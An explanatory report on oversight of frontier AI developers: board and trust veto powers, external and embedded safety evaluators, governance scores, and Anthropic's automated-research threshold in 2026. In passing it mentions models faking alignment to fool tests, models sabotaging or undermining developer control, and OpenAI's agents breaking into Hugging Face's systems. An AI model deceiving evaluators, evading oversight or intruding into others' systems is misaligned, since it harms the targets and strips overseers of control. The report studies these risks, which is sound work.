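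The backgrounds of the people involved give that view some support. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, the kind of body the White House accord of September 2026 also calls for. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be very good at questioning executives, and Narasimhan's industry has a lot of experience with safety trials. But neither has a background in testing AI models, so they would probably need someone else to tell them that a reassuring result came from a weak test.

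Ordinary shareholders can do little to force a pause or prevent one. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), argues that they will have no voice and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This helps protect a promise to pause, because shareholders who cannot outvote the founders cannot force them to hurry. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that purpose. The directors are therefore free to pause, but the law does not specify when they should. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit became costly.

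### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a board committee with a wider power to intervene. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and require reports from the leaders, and the board can reverse it. In the framework text that Stelling and colleagues quote, this power applies whatever argument the leaders used. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval, so it goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

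The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made commitments to them. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

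This is a real power to refuse, and OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw than Anthropic found its pause, because OpenAI made the promise to public officials who could take it to court. The committee's independence is less clear. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. At the time of the change, the Foundation's other directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards. The committee gets evidence by asking the company's leaders for reports, so it also depends mainly on the people it oversees.

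Google DeepMind has published much less. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version replaced them with "appropriate governance function". Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase who sits on the body, what information it receives, or whether it can refuse anything. The councils may work well, but all belong to the company whose models they would have to hold back.

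### The five days in November 2023

A formal power can still fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. Few boards of large technology companies were more independent. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design that structure so that the company could resist commercial pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's staff, venture capitalists and Microsoft, the company's main investor, all pressed for Altman's return. Many staff held valuable equity, and nearly all threatened to leave for Microsoft. After five days, Altman was chief executive again and two of the directors who had voted against him had resigned.

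Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss him. The directors lost because employees could take their work elsewhere, and because the board gave the public only a brief, vague explanation. Staff who stood to lose a lot of money had little reason to believe the loss was necessary.

The case is imperfect evidence about a pause. Firing a popular chief executive is far more drastic than delaying one model, and employees would be less likely to revolt over a delay of a few weeks. But a year-long pause at the most valuable stage of a race might provoke a similar reaction. More money is also at stake now. The crisis threatened an OpenAI valuation of more than $80 billion, while Reuters put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion.

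Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening. The Trust has to work through directors who also answer to shareholders, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely but also keeps the trustees from acting quickly when they are right.

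### What twelve companies have written down

These arrangements are unusual in being public. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

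The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practice would have reached 75. Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35 and Google DeepMind 12. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because companies have failed to adopt known methods, since other industries have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Methods for measuring the dangers of a new AI model are harder to copy from elsewhere.

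| What the framework should describe | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Another oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |
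| No interference with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to proceed or stop, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They did much worse at describing anyone who could challenge the decision. Seven scored 10 per cent or less for a challenge function, seven scored zero for internal audit, and nine scored 10 per cent or less for a board risk committee. Stelling and colleagues conclude that independent oversight is largely undocumented.

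The study covers only published frameworks, so a company may have strict internal procedures that are scored as "undocumented", or may not follow the policy it has published. Promises are also easier for smaller developers to make. The Emirati company G42 scored 38 per cent on governance, above OpenAI, but it was less likely to have a model that would require it to act on its promises. The scores mostly measure whether a commitment exists, rather than how good it is, and they involve a fair amount of judgment. Anthropic's scores also describe its policy before the 2026 rewrite. The current policy lets external reviewers publish their criticisms, so a zero in the last row would now be too low.

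### Would a real veto make outside review unnecessary?

A board has several advantages over an outside reviewer. It can meet before a release, see trade secrets, question employees and order the company to stop. Directors of a Delaware company also have a legal right to inspect its books and records. A reviewer who can only publish an opinion depends on others to act on it. If a board is independent and willing to refuse, external review of the same evidence may seem to add only delay.

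Directors who inspect the records of a safety test will find only what the testers recorded. Anthropic's 2024 evaluations lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and a director without technical help would have had little chance of noticing. Management may also fail to tell the board that there is a decision to make. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI in 2023, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair replied that an outside law firm had found that worries about product safety were not behind the board's dismissal of Altman. But the board could have been badly informed about safety whatever its reasons for dismissing him.

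A simple model shows how much this matters. For a veto to stop a dangerous release, evidence of the danger has to reach the board, the board has to refuse, and the refusal has to hold. Let e, r and h be the chances of these three steps, each assuming that the one before it has happened. The chance of stopping the release is then

e × r × h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that management's tests and reports reveal the danger 40 per cent of the time, the board then refuses 90 per cent of the time, and its refusal holds 80 per cent of the time. The chance of stopping the release is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29 per cent. A board that always refused would raise this only to 32 per cent. An outside reviewer who caught half of what management missed would raise the chance of revealing the danger to 70 per cent and the chance of stopping the release to about 50 per cent. If the board had no power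 to refuse, the reviewer's findings could not stop the release through the board.

The result depends on how many dangers management's reports miss. If they already revealed 95 per cent, the same reviewer would raise the total only from 68 to 70 per cent, which might not be worth a month's delay. Nobody has measured this share for an AI company. But the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, suggests that reports reveal a smaller share of dangers when a finding of danger would be expensive, which is also when a company most needs its board to refuse.

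Review could also make a refusal last longer. In 2023, OpenAI's directors asked employees and investors to accept a huge loss based on the board's judgment alone. A board that could cite a published finding by specialists with no stake in the company would be harder to dismiss as confused or disloyal. A reviewer who finds a serious fault, in turn, needs someone inside the company with the authority to act on it within days.

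Anthropic has most of the parts for such an arrangement, but nothing requires the board and the Trust to wait for the reviewer's comments before they consider a report. Trustees who want to read the comments first can withhold approval, but only when Anthropic has to ask for it.

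## What can outside reviewers see, publish and stop?

In section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic promises an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it is past the company's automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted, so management cannot overrule the trustees on this.

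Anthropic therefore doesn't need a reviewer for a nearly complete public report, even if the model could replace all of the company's researchers. Readers can judge the report's reasoning for themselves, which seems to be why no reviewer is required, but they can't tell whether the tests were good or whether the company left something out. A reviewer who could question the staff might find out.

A summary table elsewhere in the policy lists external review among Anthropic's plans for any model past the threshold, regardless of redactions. But a footnote describes the table as only an overview, so the narrower rule presumably applies. The Trust can request a review when that rule doesn't require one. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

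Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. They must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and anyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic also says reviewers should have reasons to be candid. For example, they should not be teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

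The reviewers see almost the whole report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. They assess the evidence and the reasoning, list the claims they dispute, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also comment on the redactions, including whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the company. They must keep secrets such as the model's architecture, size and cost, but they may criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review.

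The timetable is the weak point. The chief executive has normally approved a report before the board receives it, and the reviewer's 30 days can begin up to a week after the board does. If Anthropic approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 March, the comments could arrive as late as 7 April. The policy does not require anyone to reopen the decision after receiving them.

Anthropic's annual procedural review cannot make up for this, because it does not cover whether a report was right. Anthropic also does not promise to publish the result.

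### How METR reviews a company

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the policy required anyone to. In October 2025, METR examined both the redacted and unredacted versions of a pilot risk report. It asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and thought the report presented the evidence clearly on the whole.

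The next review was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review judging that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion itself may still have been right. This was external review in the full sense, because METR had seen non-public evidence and was free to publish an unwelcome finding. When the review came out, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models the report covered, had been on the market since February.

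Besides commenting on companies' assessments, METR makes its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR states at the start of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

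Because METR has the right to say that a redaction mattered, a company can remove a test result from the public version but cannot pass the report off as complete. If the result has no bearing on the conclusion, METR's general statement still holds. If it does, METR has to flag the gap, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

By October 2026, METR was asking for more access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

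An investigation that summer shows why METR wanted this. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the on-site work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even then, according to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

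METR has traditionally accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies, but no payment for its evaluations. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important to them. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

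### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company instead of testing its models from a distance. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

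Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Both companies described looser terms to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

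Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training and speak with staff. But as of October, the company had not settled the standards for access, reporting or funding. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can refuse to approve Faculty's report.

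Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture profits from selling Claude, so it has a reason to want Claude to look safe, although it is large enough not to depend on one client, and Faculty may still do an excellent job. Accenture seems unlikely to pass the conflict rules in section 3.6, but those rules cover reviewers of Risk Reports, not embedded evaluators. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

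### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI named four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but he still welcomes the choice of groups because nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

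Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, some of OpenAI's private tests, and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment and must approve each member of the team. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

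Apollo has longer, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it might look bad. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides which ones Apollo may approach freely. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

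This makes it hard for a worried employee to tip off the evaluators in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

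Employees may also be wary of talking to outside reviewers. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

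The agreement places similar limits on what Apollo can publish. If, for example, an approved employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

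Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious omission for a promise to pause development, because a company is most likely to first encounter a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model. However, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee.

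### How much is a clean report worth?

Narrow access matters most when a reviewer finds nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. A reviewer with wide access would find such a problem 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports no problem, the chance that one exists falls to

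(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5 per cent.

If narrow access lets the reviewer find the problem only 25 per cent of the time, the same clean report lowers the chance that the problem exists from 20 per cent to 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16 per cent. Readers learn very little from it, but the headline would be the same in both cases. This is why the evaluators fought for the right to describe what they could not examine.

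EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. An inconclusive finding would be disappointing but honest, and more useful than a reassuring result from a weak test.

### Are there enough good reviewers?

A company asked to accept outside review could fairly object that hardly anyone is both qualified and independent. The main evaluation groups are small, and METR is involved in almost every arrangement described here. METR (2025) reported in November that it also helps companies write their safety policies, so it is partly reviewing a system it helped design.

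The science of evaluation is also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She expects evaluations to become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

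But the company's own staff face these scientific problems too, and an outside team can notice that the insiders' test was weak without having a perfect one itself. These problems are a good reason to distrust confident verdicts from either side, and perhaps to prefer two imperfect teams to one.

Independence is harder, because people learn to evaluate frontier models by working with the companies that build them. Specialist groups depend on those companies for access, while a big consulting firm has other income but may also have other business to protect. Anthropic's rule excludes groups whose reputation depends "entirely" on AI companies, so most specialists can still qualify. Few would if the rule excluded every group whose reputation depends largely on those companies. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.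 This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave each laboratory with fewer evaluators from an already small group.

METR's record is the best evidence so far that a reviewer can publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access. After METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's February report, Anthropic brought it in to investigate incidents involving Claude, and METR published a critical-issue assessment of the company's automated research in November. But one case involving a well-known organisation doesn't show that a smaller group would fare as well.

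Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that reviewers need a viable business model. An industry levy paid into a common fund would let someone other than the company under review hire the reviewer, but the company could still refuse to give the reviewer access.

### Proposals for proper audits

An auditor normally checks a company against a standard that the company did not write. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the one-page document did not explain how. Proposals since then mostly set rules for the reviewers' working conditions.

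More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition that Accenture would fail. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI issued its own principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is less clear why a finding that the company misjudged a threshold should wait.

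Rules like these would make reviews easier to compare, but they do not define how safe a model has to be. A reviewer could meet all of them and still have only the company's own framework to judge the model by. That may be enough for a conditional pause commitment. In a useful compliance review, the reviewer would judge whether the company kept its promise in substance by checking whether the tests could have detected the capability, whether the evidence supported the decision, and whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic's annual review could become this kind of review if the company let the reviewer question its conclusions as well as its procedures. A full audit would also include verifying the underlying evidence, for example by rerunning the tests on the same model.

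### Government testers

Government institutes avoid some of these problems because taxpayers fund them and they have no product to sell. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes as well as private groups. It said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4.

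These tests come early enough for the company to change its plans. A government institute may also be able to use classified information about weapons that is unavailable to private evaluators. But the cooperation is voluntary, and a developer that disliked the results could still release the model. OpenAI also promised to report the assessors' findings only "where possible and relevant".

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | What do reviewers see? | What may they publish? | Must a decision wait? |
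|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Not specified in the policy | Nearly unredacted Risk Report | Everything except confidential details | No |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not specified in the policy | No promise of publication | No |
| METR's four-company assessment | METR and the companies, by agreement | METR takes no fee, by its usual practice | Internal models and raw reasoning | Its own conclusions, noting important redactions | No |
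| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access promised, details unsettled | Anthropic may require approval | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | A few models, some private tests, transcripts | Results on released models, after redactions | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not announced | Agreed models, records and employees | Conclusions, but not always the evidence | No |
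| Government institutes | Company and institute, by agreement | Taxpayers | Models before release | Varies, and companies may summarise | No |

### Review without a veto

The last column supports the objection that review without power over the decision is only better-informed transparency, which is true by the definitions used here. When METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May, it could not take Claude Opus 4.6 off the market or make Anthropic write a better argument.

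Information can still change a decision if it reaches the right people in time. In October 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its report before publication. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release because of Transluce's unredacted findings. Anthropic's trustees could refuse to approve a Risk Report when they have a vote. In each case the reviewer depends on someone else to act on the evidence. Those people may read the findings and do nothing, and the public may never know that they had a choice.

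Giving the reviewer a veto would remove that weakness but create others. A company that selects its own reviewers would have a much stronger reason to select lenient ones. A small nonprofit would be responsible for blocking a product worth billions, perhaps on the basis of a test it didn't fully trust. If the nonprofit was wrong, nobody could easily overrule it or hold it to account.

A more modest rule would leave the decision to the company but make it wait until the reviewer had reported. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report. If each of its two to four Risk Reports a year held up a decision for 30 days, the delays would total 60 to 120 days a year, which is a lot for a company racing its competitors. But Anthropic could share the draft with the reviewer when it asks its own staff for comments, so that the two reviews ran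 at the same time. It could also limit the wait to models significantly more capable than any it had already assessed.

If the reviewer found that a report did not support its conclusion, the company could then be required to get consent from its board and trustees before going ahead. The chief executive could no longer dismiss the finding alone, and the reviewer would not have to decide alone whether the company could proceed. If Anthropic had adopted both rules before February 2026, METR's finding would have reached the trustees while they could still refuse consent.

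## What happened when Anthropic met its threshold for automated research?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. Five days earlier, METR had published two reports on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. One reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August Risk Report. The other gave METR's own assessment of the same threshold, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data.

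### "By less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published the 186-page August report on the 14th. It covered February to July and rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, noted that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models did so well that their scores no longer showed much about what they could not do.

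The remaining evidence was about the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

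METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate, but it could equally describe a factor of 1.2, and the difference matters to readers judging how worried to be. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It still found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

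### What METR measured

METR's own assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of what Anthropic supplied, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring research acceleration met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

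The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before.

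Outsiders could not have established this from public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only those could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to make. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed one of them, Model 2, in August, and that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 and two other unreleased models, Models 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

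METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting human researchers, and only a little from AI working alone.

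Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR found such self-reports hard to interpret, and they may well be inflated. But even if productivity did rise twelvefold, the pace of research might only double, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

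In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had tried to measure productivity from Anthropic's code. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. His result concerned productivity, so it did not contradict Anthropic's August claim about pace.

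METR also said its estimate could be wrong. According to the German reprint in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, which could make 1.9 too low. It could also be too high, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The threshold is a ratio, so a slow start makes recent progress look much faster by comparison. If a more typical pace for those years would have been 20 per cent higher, the same recent progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

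### Did the published figures meet Anthropic's definition?

Anthropic's acceleration condition requires progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. METR's estimate of 1.9 times falls just short, but its uncertainty interval extends well above 2. METR also used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may not be the period Anthropic uses.

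Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. Call the old pace 1 and the present pace 2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2, and the present pace is

2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times that.

If AI's share stayed at 80 per cent, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.67 for AI to have doubled it, since progress without AI would then run at 1.33. This calculation is rough because METR has not published its reasoning about the share and because AI's contribution may not simply add to everything else. It suggests that METR's central estimates fell short of the definition in October, and that a further rise of about a third in the overall pace would have met it.

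The evidence fits the requirement that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's definition also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months and saw "a significant risk" of faster acceleration, which is weaker than calling it likely. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

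Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The interval is so wide that it is reasonable to think either that she is right or that the company was just below the threshold. METR's work narrowed the dispute to a small range around the threshold but did not settle it.

### What readers could not check

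METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers did not see METR's analysis of the bottlenecks or most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions on risk, say that Anthropic had made important cuts, and list in a table the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

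In the text that uncutnews.ch reprints, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

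Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a good one, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could increase the danger METR was worried about. Still, it does not explain why a second independent team could not examine the same evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it.

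McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His opinion matters more than an ordinary executive's because, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, he is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and so one of the policy's two final decision-makers.

### Three statements in nine days

The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. According to Zinner's comparison of the two versions, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added on 2 November that this had already occurred. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its reports three days after the amendment.

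On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had now determined that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were the company's "overall rate of progress" and the abilities it expected later models to have, not its observations of the current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current models as exceeding the threshold.

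All three statements can be true. On 2 November, Anthropic was forecasting a decision it had not yet made. The system card covers one model, while the determination covers the company's pace of progress, and the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. For example, a hypothetical company's models might be improving 1.8 times as fast as before, while early results from its next two models point to 2.5 times. That company could truthfully say that it has met the threshold even though its newest product has not.

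There is a good argument for counting expected progress when judging whether a threshold has been met. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A company that waited until it was certain of the trend would take precautions too late.

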